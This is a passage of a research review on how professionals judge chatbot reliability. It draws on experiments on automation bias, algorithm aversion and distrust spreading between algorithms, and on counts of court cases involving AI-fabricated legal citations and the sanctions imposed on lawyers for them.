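A professional who has no firm view of a chatbot can still judge each answer by its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well this works in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They showed 301 US adults 40 questions each, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The multiple-choice questions came from school and professional exams and the short-answer questions from a trivia collection, so most participants had to rely on the explanation.

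The researchers summarised the estimates with a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt that the explanations did not convey.

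Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Confidence rose with each increase in length. Across all three models, there was no real difference in AUC, a measure of how well people's confidence separated correct from incorrect answers (0.5 is chance). It was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the version with only the answer and phrase. A lawyer who finds a detailed case summary more convincing than a short one may be making the same mistake. Schwartz, for example, pointed to the detailed facts in the cases the chatbot had invented.

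Steyvers and colleagues simulated a chatbot that expressed doubt when its internal probability was low and confidence when it was high, and participants' estimates of its reliability became more accurate. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because they had nothing better to replace the answers they doubted, whereas a professional can look the answer up.

People also overestimated how often the models were right, partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% correct. The choice of questions less easily explains why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% were not significantly better at this than the rest, but probably few of them were experts, so the result doesn't show that a cardiologist would do as badly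 in cardiology.

References are another cue, and the one that should matter most to lawyers and academics. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults answers to nine questions on public affairs, such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Each answer was always worded the same way, but one group also saw clickable references. The references raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale.

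For seven of the questions, the researchers sometimes replaced one good link with a broken or irrelevant one. This did not measurably change participants' trust. Participants who were given references spent about six seconds longer on each page, but nothing suggests they noticed the bad links.

This is evidence that references can reassure people who don't check them, but the effect is small. In the test of whether people notice bad links, participants could also easily miss the problem, because only one link was bad and nobody had asked them to verify anything. Academics who will cite a reference under their own name have more reason to check the link.

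One feature, coloured highlighting, lowered trust by 0.16 points overall. Some participants saw it on statements for which Google had found conflicting evidence or none, and for half of the questions on average they also saw a second colour on well-supported statements. Because the study measured trust in the whole answer, we can't tell whether people became more doubtful of the poorly supported statements in particular or of everything.

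### What other people say

Li and Aral also tested the influence of other users. Under some answers, they displayed the percentage of users who had supposedly found the AI's information on the topic helpful. They chose this number at random, so it was unrelated to accuracy. Trust was 0.21 points lower when the figure was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%. This difference is more than twice the effect of adding references, although the two comparisons are not quite alike. A respected colleague may have more influence than a percentage from strangers, but the experiment did not test that.

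The influence of colleagues, employers, training and news on professionals' beliefs about chatbots is mostly inferred. Interviews with lawyers, doctors and researchers focused on how they use chatbots and check the answers, so they provide little evidence of where those beliefs came from. One exception is Schwartz, a lawyer who had heard of ChatGPT from his children and from articles, neither of which was a professional source. The American Bar Association has told lawyers to understand generative AI, but that doesn't show how many have learned to.

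Lawyers can learn from a headline that chatbots invent cases. It would be more useful to know that a particular product usually finds the right case and then misdescribes it, but they can't learn that until someone tests the product and publishes the results. News coverage favours striking errors, such as the "basilar ganglia", over less memorable ones that could do more harm.

Professionals could fill this gap by comparing the chatbot mistakes they catch, but they may prefer to keep quiet. Yang and colleagues found that clinicians thought less of a physician who relied mainly on AI. A doctor who worries about this has a reason not to mention that a chatbot nearly misled her. If she stays quiet, other doctors have to discover the problem themselves.

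### Why ordinary use teaches so little

Some professionals learn a chatbot's weaknesses by using it. The London medical students found invented references by looking them up, and the Dutch doctors noticed that models favoured American standards. In each case the user already knew the right answer or checked straight away.

An error that nobody checks looks exactly like a correct answer. Take a lawyer who trusts a chatbot because it has given her fifty good answers in a row. If it gets a share *e* of answers wrong, and she checks *n* of them at random, the chance that she finds no errors is

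(1 − *e*)ⁿ

Suppose a professional has used fifty chatbot answers and found no errors. If she checked all fifty, she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 6%, because at that rate she would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none. If she checked only five, she would still have had about a one in three chance of finding no errors from a chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time. If she checked none, she would have found no errors whatever the error rate.

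People rarely check a chatbot's answers at random, which makes their estimates of its reliability worse. Suppose a chatbot gives a lawyer 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, but only five of the wrong ones look odd. She checks only the answers that look odd, finds five errors, and concludes that the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and that she can tell when. Both conclusions are false, but another year of using the chatbot in the same way would seem to confirm them. Many members of the public share her confidence. ABC News reports that in a poll by the health research organisation KFF, 56% of people who regularly use chatbots for health information were confident they could tell what was true.

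Mistakes sometimes come to light later, but this depends on someone else noticing them. An opposing lawyer will look up the cases in a brief, but probably never sees an internal memo. A patient may recover despite a chatbot's wrong suggestion, or go to another doctor. A reader of a paper may never open its references. Even when an error is found, the person who asked the chatbot may no longer remember which answer it came from or why she believed it.

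Greater trust may also lead people to check less and so find fewer errors, though the evidence here is only correlational. In Li and Aral's experiment, frequent users of AI trusted its answers more, as heavier users did in the 2024 university survey. Participants in the experiment also spent about one second less on the page for each additional point on the trust scale.

Surveys of the public offer a rough check on whether wider use changes trust. Quinnipiac University (2025) found in April 2025 that 37% of Americans used AI to research topics. By March 2026 the figure was 51%, but the share who trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time was largely unchanged, at 21% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). People may still have learned from using AI. An influx of new users could hide a change among experienced ones, and a person can get better at choosing which answers to trust while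 trusting the same number.

People can also fail to recognize a chatbot's good answers. If a doctor dismisses a correct suggestion and never orders the test that would confirm it, she won't find out that she was wrong. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, people can always go on avoiding AI, however good it becomes, because someone who never tries it gets no evidence against a low opinion of it.

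## What does research on automation say happens to trust after a visible failure?

Lawyers who use a chatbot usually have to find its errors themselves, but a news story about a court case that a chatbot invented shows them an error somebody else has already found. Psychologists were studying how people respond to machines' errors long before chatbots existed, and two of their best-known findings seem to conflict. Research on automation bias finds that people follow automated aids even when they know the aids make mistakes, while research on algorithm aversion finds that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when their own mistakes are larger.

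### Relying on an aid that makes mistakes

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported the classic experiment on automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, as if flying a plane. They also had to press the correct button whenever the plane passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Each student faced 100 of these events over eight flights.

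Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and displayed instructions. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss an event or give a wrong instruction, but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The table shows the average number of events the students handled correctly. The 6.0 is calculated from the other published averages.

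| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Missing an event because the aid doesn't announce it is an *omission error*, and following a wrong instruction is a *commission error*. On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught the mistakes by glancing at the gauges or map. Only one of these students made no commission errors, and nearly a quarter made all six.

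The aid still helped overall. It led to about 11 more correct responses on the events it got right and about six fewer on the others, so it was worth having unless the new kind of error did nearly twice as much harm as an ordinary one. A student who treated each announcement as a reminder to check the instruments could have had the benefit while avoiding most of the added errors.

The students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid. It was 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in giving instructions, but on average they put it at 81% or 82%. In Lee and See's terms, they relied on the aid too much despite trusting it too little. Errors were more closely related to the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments, which correlated at 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors. A news story that lowers a lawyer's opinion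 of chatbots may therefore do little to stop her relying on one when she is busy.

Skitka's team also tested remedies on 144 students. Adding a co-pilot made no measurable difference. Neither did telling students that they must verify every instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors. This makes sense, because people can check a wrong instruction but may not notice a missing one. Similarly, a chatbot's answer may leave out an important study or case, and a warning about fabrications is unlikely to make anyone look for it.

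Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in their 2010 research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Their explanation centers on attention. People with several tasks look less often at whatever the machine is handling, and practice alone does not correct this.

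Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the student experiment as a warning about modern cockpits. Undergraduates at a desktop computer are very different from pilots in a cockpit, but Skitka mentions a companion study in which pairs of pilots also showed automation bias. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment that found the bias in doctors too. Forty clinicians examined knee scans for torn ligaments, and their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with an AI's help. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors to automation bias. As with the students, the aid prevented many more errors than it caused.

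### Abandoning the better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. Their five experiments had 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory played admissions officers at a business school. They predicted how real past students had ranked among their classmates, using information such as test scores and work experience.

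The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned after each one how far off the forecast was. Another saw the model's forecasts and the correct answers, a third saw both their own results and the model's, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for ten predictions, each of which earned a $1 bonus if it came within five percentiles of the correct answer.

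The model's forecasts earned $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for the participants' own. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, and the same happened in all four experiments that varied what people saw. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. In three of the four comparisons, even the people who saw it do better were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

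People forgave human errors more readily than the model's. Seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments. Seeing the human's forecasts lowered confidence in the human in only one, even though the human made larger errors.

The largest experiment suggests that people did not become too pessimistic about the model. In it, 1,036 people recruited online predicted each US state's rank by number of departing airline passengers. They also estimated how many of the 50 ranks they and the model would each get exactly right.

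| Ranks exactly right, out of 50 | Estimate by people who had seen no forecasts | Estimate by people who had seen both forecasters | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Participant | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |

People who had seen both forecasters perform gave estimates about half as high for each, though still far too high. Seeing the forecasts made people's expectations more accurate, but it also made them more likely to bet on the worse forecaster, even if they thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Among people who thought so, 55% of those who had seen the model's forecasts bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

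After a publicised fabrication, a survey might find that lawyers have a more realistic idea of how often chatbots are wrong. They could still be making worse decisions about when to use one, because the decision also depends on how often they, or a junior colleague, would be wrong.

### How both findings can be true

The two studies differ in whether people could see the errors. In Skitka's, a gauge in its red zone went back to normal after ten seconds if nobody pressed the button, so a student could miss an event and never find out. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the correct answer appeared after every practice forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use an algorithm when they don't see its errors.

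Checking also took some participants more effort than others. Skitka's students had to look away from a constantly moving target to check, while the forecasters received the correct answers without any effort.

Finally, ignoring the aid made more work for the students, who then had to watch all the instruments themselves. Forecasters who rejected the model had no extra work, because everyone made the ten forecasts anyway. The forecasters also had to rely on the model entirely or not at all, which may have made it less attractive. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), a follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues, people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Lawyers can edit a chatbot's draft, so they may be less averse to it than the forecasters were to the model.

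A lawyer might read about *Mata v. Avianca* and decide never to use a chatbot. The error is obvious, a court has already done the checking, and the decision doesn't make her work any harder at the time. A month later, she has a filing due in an hour. The chatbot's answer looks fine, checking it would take 20 minutes, and doing the research herself would take longer than she has. She could easily show algorithm aversion in a survey and automation bias at work.

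### From one gauge to the next

A failure may also affect trust in things that did not fail. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, gives the example of a car with several automated features, including adaptive cruise control. If the cruise control fails, a driver may lose trust in it alone (*component-specific trust*) or in the car's other automated features as well (*system-wide trust*). Lopez considers it an open question which kind of trust people show.

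David Keller and Stephen Rice's *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009) tested whether people trust automated aids individually or as one system. Participants in a simulated flight had two aids, one perfectly reliable and one not. They tended to treat the aids as a single unit, so the unreliable one lowered their trust in the reliable one. In Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, 36 people monitored two gauges while steering a simulated drone. Each gauge had its own aid, and the aids differed in reliability. The results again pointed towards system-wide trust, as did later experiments with more gauges.

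Suppose one automated aid is always right and another is right 70% of the time. Someone who treats them as a unit might expect both to be right 85% of the time. She would then check the perfect aid more than she needs to and the poor one less than she should. A professional who trusts everything a chatbot does equally would make the same mistakes, checking the paragraphs it shortens too carefully and its citations not carefully enough.

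The two aids in these experiments did similar jobs on the same screen, so it was natural to treat them as one system. People would have to generalise further to distrust one organisation's software because another's had failed.

### From one algorithm to another

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports that people generalize from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms. The paper describes 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants, on failures in government services. In the basic design, half of the participants read about an algorithm that had made a serious error, and the other half read the same story about a person. Everyone then rated how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to make such an error elsewhere.

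Several of the experiments used real news articles, which the researchers edited to create the version about a person. One article described Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas. The state had given her 56 hours of home care a week, until an algorithm cut this to 32 without explanation. Participants rated the chance that an algorithm in Kentucky would also get disability benefits wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

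| Participants and topic | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Online sample, disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Representative US sample, social security | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| People trained or working in technology, benefit fraud | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Online sample, unemployment benefits | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The same, after reading that the algorithms or people vary widely | 4.64 | 4.45 |

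Longoni and colleagues call this *algorithmic transference*. The differences are consistent but modest. In the technology sample, a randomly chosen person who had read about an algorithm would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time.

The researchers' explanation is that people think algorithms are much more alike than people are, just as they tend to think members of an unfamiliar group are all the same. When the researchers asked 502 participants how similar to one another the algorithms or people doing such work were likely to be, the average answer was 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people, again out of 7. This difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected failures.

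People who knew more about AI were just as prone to the effect. The 202 people in the technology sample had trained or worked in computing, engineering or other high-tech fields, and their ratings differed by about as much as everyone else's. In the experiment with 502 participants, people who scored well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised from an algorithm's failure as readily as people who scored badly. The test covered general knowledge, though, so someone could do well on it without knowing how two particular products differ.

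Information about the algorithms did make a difference. Participants who read that different contractors trained the algorithms for different states, and that the algorithms had very little in common, expected another algorithm to fail about as often as another person. This information should not have mattered if people simply disliked algorithms or held them to a higher standard. But the passage came close to telling participants what to answer, so a milder reminder might not work as well.

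The effect also disappeared when participants read that a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help. Their average rating was 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm working alone. Lawyers and doctors usually see themselves as that person, so they may think a story about an unchecked chatbot doesn't apply to them, even though Skitka's students were also supposed to check their aid and often did not.

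The main experiments lacked a comparison group that hadn't read about a failure, so they did not directly measure how much the failure changed people's minds. Participants may already have expected more errors from algorithms than from people, in which case the story did not cause the whole gap. The researchers partly addressed this by telling participants in some experiments that between 35% and 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate on average.

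Other experiments also find that distrust spreads from one system to others. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) describe two in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. In one, by Richardson and colleagues, a poorly performing algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. In the other, by Manoli and colleagues, people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general. Participants generalised less when a person behaved the same way.

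When distrust spreads from one algorithm to another, it can lead people to forgo help they need. Longoni and colleagues asked parents how willing they would be to apply for family benefits if their own state used an algorithm, or a person, to calculate them. Parents who had read about another state's faulty algorithm were less willing to apply than those who had read about a person's errors (3.97 against 2.93, where 7 means unlikely to apply). The study measured stated intentions, not actual applications.

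### From one task to another

Biswas and colleagues studied a situation closer to everyday chatbot use, in which one system does several jobs, some better than others. They had 240 US adults work with a simulated AI assistant whose scripted answers were right 30% of the time for spotting grammatical errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, and the order of the tasks varied.

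On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. This let the researchers compare each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, would require:

change in belief = (result − current belief) / (*n*₀ + *t*)

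The result is 100 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *t* is the number of answers seen so far, including the latest. The number *n*₀ measures how firmly a person held her initial belief, as a number of imaginary earlier answers. To estimate it, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong.

For example, suppose someone starts out believing that the AI is right 60% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen five answers. If the AI's first answer is wrong, her estimate should fall by 10 points, to 50%, because (0 − 60) / (5 + 1) = −10. If the AI gets three of ten answers right, her estimate should end at 40%.

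Participants moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as the rule required. At that rate, the person in the example would finish at about 50% instead of 40%. Part of the shortfall may come from measurement, because the estimates of *n*₀ relied on answers to hypothetical questions, and random error in those answers would make people look less responsive than they were. Fewer than half of the 7,200 trials passed the strictest quality checks, though looser checks gave similar results.

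This slow learning is compatible with algorithm aversion, in which people react strongly to errors. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also revised their beliefs too little, since they still expected far too many perfect forecasts after watching the model make mistakes. Their choices changed more than their beliefs justified. So after a public failure, a professional might become much less willing to use a chatbot even though her estimate of its error rate barely changes.

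Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A participant who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher than another's typically began the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from Bayes' rule, on the grounds that the tasks were unrelated and participants should have started each one afresh.

That standard seems too strict. Participants knew they were dealing with the same AI, and its performance on one task is probably some guide to its general quality. A careful reasoner would carry over some of her belief, and the right amount depends on how strongly the AI's abilities on different tasks are correlated. We can't judge from the experiment whether 3 points in 10 is too much, because the researchers chose the three accuracy levels themselves.

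### When generalising makes sense

If a lawyer learns that chatbot A invents cases, how much she should worry about chatbot B depends on how likely the two are to share the cause of that fault.

Suppose there is a chance *s* that inventing cases is a fault of all chatbots. Otherwise each product has the fault independently with probability *q*. Once she knows that A has it, the chance that B does too is

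P(B has it | A has it) = (*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*²) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*)

Let *q* be 20%. If she thinks a shared cause is as likely as not (*s* = 50%), the news about A should raise her estimate for B from 60% to 87%. If she thinks a shared cause is very unlikely (*s* = 5%), her estimate should rise only from 24% to 37%. These numbers are invented, but they show that two people can reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same story.

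Government benefit systems probably belong near the lower figure. Longoni and colleagues point out that agencies hire various contractors or build their own systems, so there is little reason to expect the systems to be alike. Lawyers belong there too, since one lawyer's dishonesty is weak evidence that another is dishonest.

Chatbots have much more in common. The argument by Kalai and colleagues about rare facts applies to all of them, and Topaz and colleagues found invented references from every model they tested. If a lawyer read about *Mata* and concluded that other chatbots without search would also invent cases, she was right, although she might have thought so simply because she believed all AI was the same.

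Because chatbots share a difficulty with rare facts, the failure in *Mata* is good evidence about how any chatbot without search will handle a request for an obscure case. It is weaker evidence about a tool that retrieves documents first, and weaker still about shortening a letter that the lawyer has pasted in. Magesh and colleagues found that the causes of errors differ even between retrieval-based tools such as Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. Someone who distrusts all AI equally will be right to doubt it on the obscure case but is probably too suspicious of it for the letter.

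### Students, gauges and professionals

Most of the participants in this research were students or people recruited online, who could lose a small bonus at most. A lawyer who files an invented case can lose her client and her reputation. That gives her a stronger reason to check, but she also has more tasks to attend to at once, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under that condition. The studies of pilots and clinicians show that professional training doesn't remove automation bias. There is less evidence about algorithm aversion among professionals. The technology workers in Longoni and colleagues' study knew about computers, but they were not judging a tool they used in their own jobs.

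The systems were also simpler than chatbots. A gauge monitor gives a short instruction that a person can check against the gauge, and a forecast is a number that soon turns out to be close or far off. A chatbot can write a page in which some sentences are right and others wrong, and the user may never learn which. Distrust might spread differently when the same answer contains both correct and incorrect statements.

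These experiments did not test whether seeing a failure makes people better at picking out the next wrong answer. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to accept or reject all of the model's forecasts as a set, and Longoni and colleagues asked for a single rating of another algorithm. Biswas and colleagues had participants decide whether to use the AI before seeing its answer, so participants could not have rejected an answer because it looked wrong.

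## Have publicised fabrications changed what professionals think and do?

When news of *Mata v. Avianca* broke in 2023, the software developer Simon Willison suspected that the story would spread widely and "inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals" against the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) looked back on this as naive. By then there was a database of many similar cases. But the database records only failures, so it doesn't show how many lawyers started checking their citations after reading about *Mata*.

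### What a good test would need

To find out whether a publicised fabrication changed how professionals judge chatbots, a researcher would have to test the same professionals before and after it, and compare them with similar professionals who had not heard about it. In each test, the participants would read a set of chatbot answers, some of them wrong, and say which ones they would use without checking.

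The comparison group matters because people also change for reasons other than the news. Suppose lawyers who followed the news accepted 50 of 100 wrong answers beforehand and 20 a year later, while lawyers who missed it went from 50 to 30 because they had gained a year's practice. The news would account for only 10 of the 30 errors that the first group now avoids. The researcher would also have to count how many right answers each group rejects, because a group that rejects more of those too may have become more suspicious in general.

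*Mata* would have been hard to study in this way. ChatGPT had been public for only about three months when Schwartz filed his brief, so few lawyers had settled habits to measure. Afterwards, it was hard to find lawyers who had not heard the story. *A Ceaseless Struggle*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes a February 2026 decision by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The court suggested that lawyers could no longer plead ignorance, given the "numerous news stories" and training sessions. However, it was ruling on what lawyers ought to know, which may differ from what they do know. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing at random which lawyers learn about a new case first.

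The evidence from courts, surveys and interviews is limited. Court records show failures but not how many lawyers used a chatbot safely. Ryser and colleagues asked people directly how fabrications had affected their trust, but only once per person, and they call for studies that follow people over time.

### How many court cases have there been?

The most widely cited count is Damien Charlotin's database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He generally leaves out mere allegations and cannot list errors that no judge wrote about. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem.

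According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the database contained 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year. That is roughly 70 decisions for 2023 and 2024 together and 640 for 2025. The software company Vaquill AI (2026) recorded a total of 2,184 in October 2026, and Robert gives 2,334 in late November.

| Date | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
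|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 | 5.4 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The total number of cases more than tripled in eleven months, but the growth seems to be slowing. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November and would reach about 200 by the end of December at the same pace.

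Part of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. Robert's figures imply that about 944 of the listed decisions date from before 2026, but the database held only 712 at the end of December 2025, so about a quarter were missing then. If a similar share of recent decisions is missing now, the fall between the first and third quarters could vanish. The drop since October is harder to explain this way, though the newest decisions are also the most likely to be missing.

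Britain shows no obvious slowdown. Matthew Lee, a barrister, keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected British cases. It had 76 entries on 3 September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 on 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). A running total can only go up, but 24 new entries in eight weeks is a lot for a list of that size.

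### How many of the cases involve lawyers?

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counts 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database by the start of June 2026. About 60% involve people representing themselves and 40% involve lawyers, which makes roughly 420 lawyers' cases. The 114 cases that Pfefferkorn analysed for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2025) came from the same database and ran up to October 2025. The number of lawyers' cases had nearly quadrupled in about eight months, although some of the additions were older cases that Charlotin had found late.

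Comparing lawyers with self-represented people gives a rough test of whether *Mata* and later sanctions made lawyers more careful. Both groups use similar chatbots, but lawyers are far more likely to have read about the sanctions or attended training on them. If the publicity mainly affected lawyers, their share of new fabrication cases should have fallen.

The lawyers' share had not fallen by the spring of 2026. Of the 50 newest entries in early May, 46 were American, and 18 of those (39%) involved lawyers, almost the same as the 40% for all American cases. The sample is small, so the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. More people have also been representing themselves in court. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* describes a surge in people using chatbots to bring their own lawsuits. This should have pushed the lawyers'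 share down even if lawyers had learned nothing, so it is surprising that the share held steady. But lawyers' use of AI was rising too, and this test can't distinguish the effect of more use from that of less care.

### Have sanctions failed to deter lawyers?

Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, argues that publicised fabrications have changed what professionals think and do. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they put a legal argument to a federal court, and judges can punish those who don't. Rodriguez found 50 decisions on whether to punish lawyers under this rule for AI fabrications. One was from 2023 (*Mata*), six were from 2024, and 43 came later. Judges imposed sanctions in more than 40 of the 50.

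Rodriguez relies on deterrence theory, which assumes that people weigh the risks and benefits of breaking a rule. Punishment then works best when it is certain, severe and swift, and he thinks Rule 11 could do better on all three. Punishment is uncertain because courts disagree about whether carelessness is enough. Under the bad-faith standard that applied in *Mata*, a lawyer for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former attorney, escaped sanctions after citing three invented cases, because the judge saw at most "extreme carelessness". Punishment is also fairly mild, with fines on individual lawyers ranging from $250 to $7,500, although one court ordered a lawyer to pay $85,567.75 towards the other side's costs. It can also be slow, because a lawyer who wants the court to punish an opponent must first give the opponent 21 days to withdraw the filing.

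Rodriguez would remove the bad-faith requirement, abolish the 21-day period for AI fabrications, and let judges award costs even when the other side has not asked for sanctions. Some judges share his pessimism. The court in an Indiana case said that earlier penalties "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent".

A calculation with invented numbers shows why small fines might not work. Suppose checking the citations in a brief takes two hours, which a lawyer values at $600. If she skips the check, there is a 1% chance that a court will fine her $5,000, so her expected fine is $50. If she cared only about money, the fine would have to reach $60,000 before the check was worth her time. Most lawyers also care about their clients and reputations, so the real threshold is probably much lower.

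The calculation also shows a limit of the theory. A lawyer who thinks, as Schwartz did, that a chatbot cannot invent a case puts the chance of a fine at zero, so a larger fine will not change her behaviour. She needs to learn that chatbots can invent cases, and the publicity around a sanction may teach her that whether the fine is $500 or $50,000. Larger fines are more likely to work on lawyers who know the risk but skip the check anyway. Lawyers have given courts both explanations.

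Penalties may already be getting tougher for lawyers. Among the 50 newest entries in May 2026, Charlotin listed amounts from $1,000 to $17,200 for nine of the 18 lawyers, including two orders to pay costs. He listed none for the 28 people who represented themselves, most of whom got a warning. If the later fall in cases is real, Rodriguez's theory is one possible explanation.

### Why more cases need not mean more carelessness

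Rodriguez's main evidence that sanctions failed is the growing number of cases. But sanctions can deter many lawyers without deterring all of them, and the number of cases depends on several other things:

cases = users × filings per user × share left unchecked × share of those with a fabrication × share of those that a court writes about

In the following invented example, lawyers become twice as careful and the number of cases still rises fivefold.

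| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers who use a chatbot for court filings | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Such filings per lawyer | 10 | 10 |
| Share filed without checking the citations | 10% | 5% |
| Share of unchecked filings with a fabrication | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those that a court writes about | 5% | 10% |
| **Resulting cases** | **100** | **500** |

Use has risen fivefold, carelessness has halved and detection has doubled, so detected fabrications have risen fivefold (5 × ½ × 2 = 5). The number of filings that contain a fabrication, detected or not, has risen from 2,000 to 5,000. Judges are therefore right to say that the problem is getting worse, but they would be wrong to conclude that the typical lawyer has learned nothing. The same arithmetic applies to the growing number of invented references in academic papers.

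Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey by the legal news service Law360 Pulse in which 54% of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI at work. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that use among summer associates, the law students who work at firms during the summer, rose from 80% in 2025 to 96% in 2026. That is an increase of only a fifth, so growth in the number of users can't explain much of the recent rise in cases, at least among young lawyers. People may be using AI for many more of their filings, but the surveys don't show that.

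Detection has probably improved. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what an invented case looks like, and Charlotin supplements tips with targeted searches and uses software to extract the details of each decision. His database did not exist until two years after *Mata*, so he is more likely to have missed early cases than recent ones. Better detection would make the growth in cases since 2023 look steeper than it was. Detection could also fall if judges come to see fabrications as routine and stop writing about them. The number of listed cases would then drop even if lawyers' work had not improved.

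Researchers could test deterrence more directly by following the lawyers whom courts have sanctioned for fabrications and counting how many submit them again. They could also check a random sample of briefs from each year to estimate the share that contain fabrications, including any that had gone unnoticed.

### Do newer chatbots invent fewer cases?

Charlotin told Robert that the decline in 2026 was largely due to better AI models and tools. If he is right, lawyers could be getting into less trouble without having become more careful.

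The evidence up to the end of 2025 is mixed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight ChatGPT models, each the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting case citations in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free archive of court decisions. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference number.

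The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best of the GPT-4o models from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model in the test. This rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

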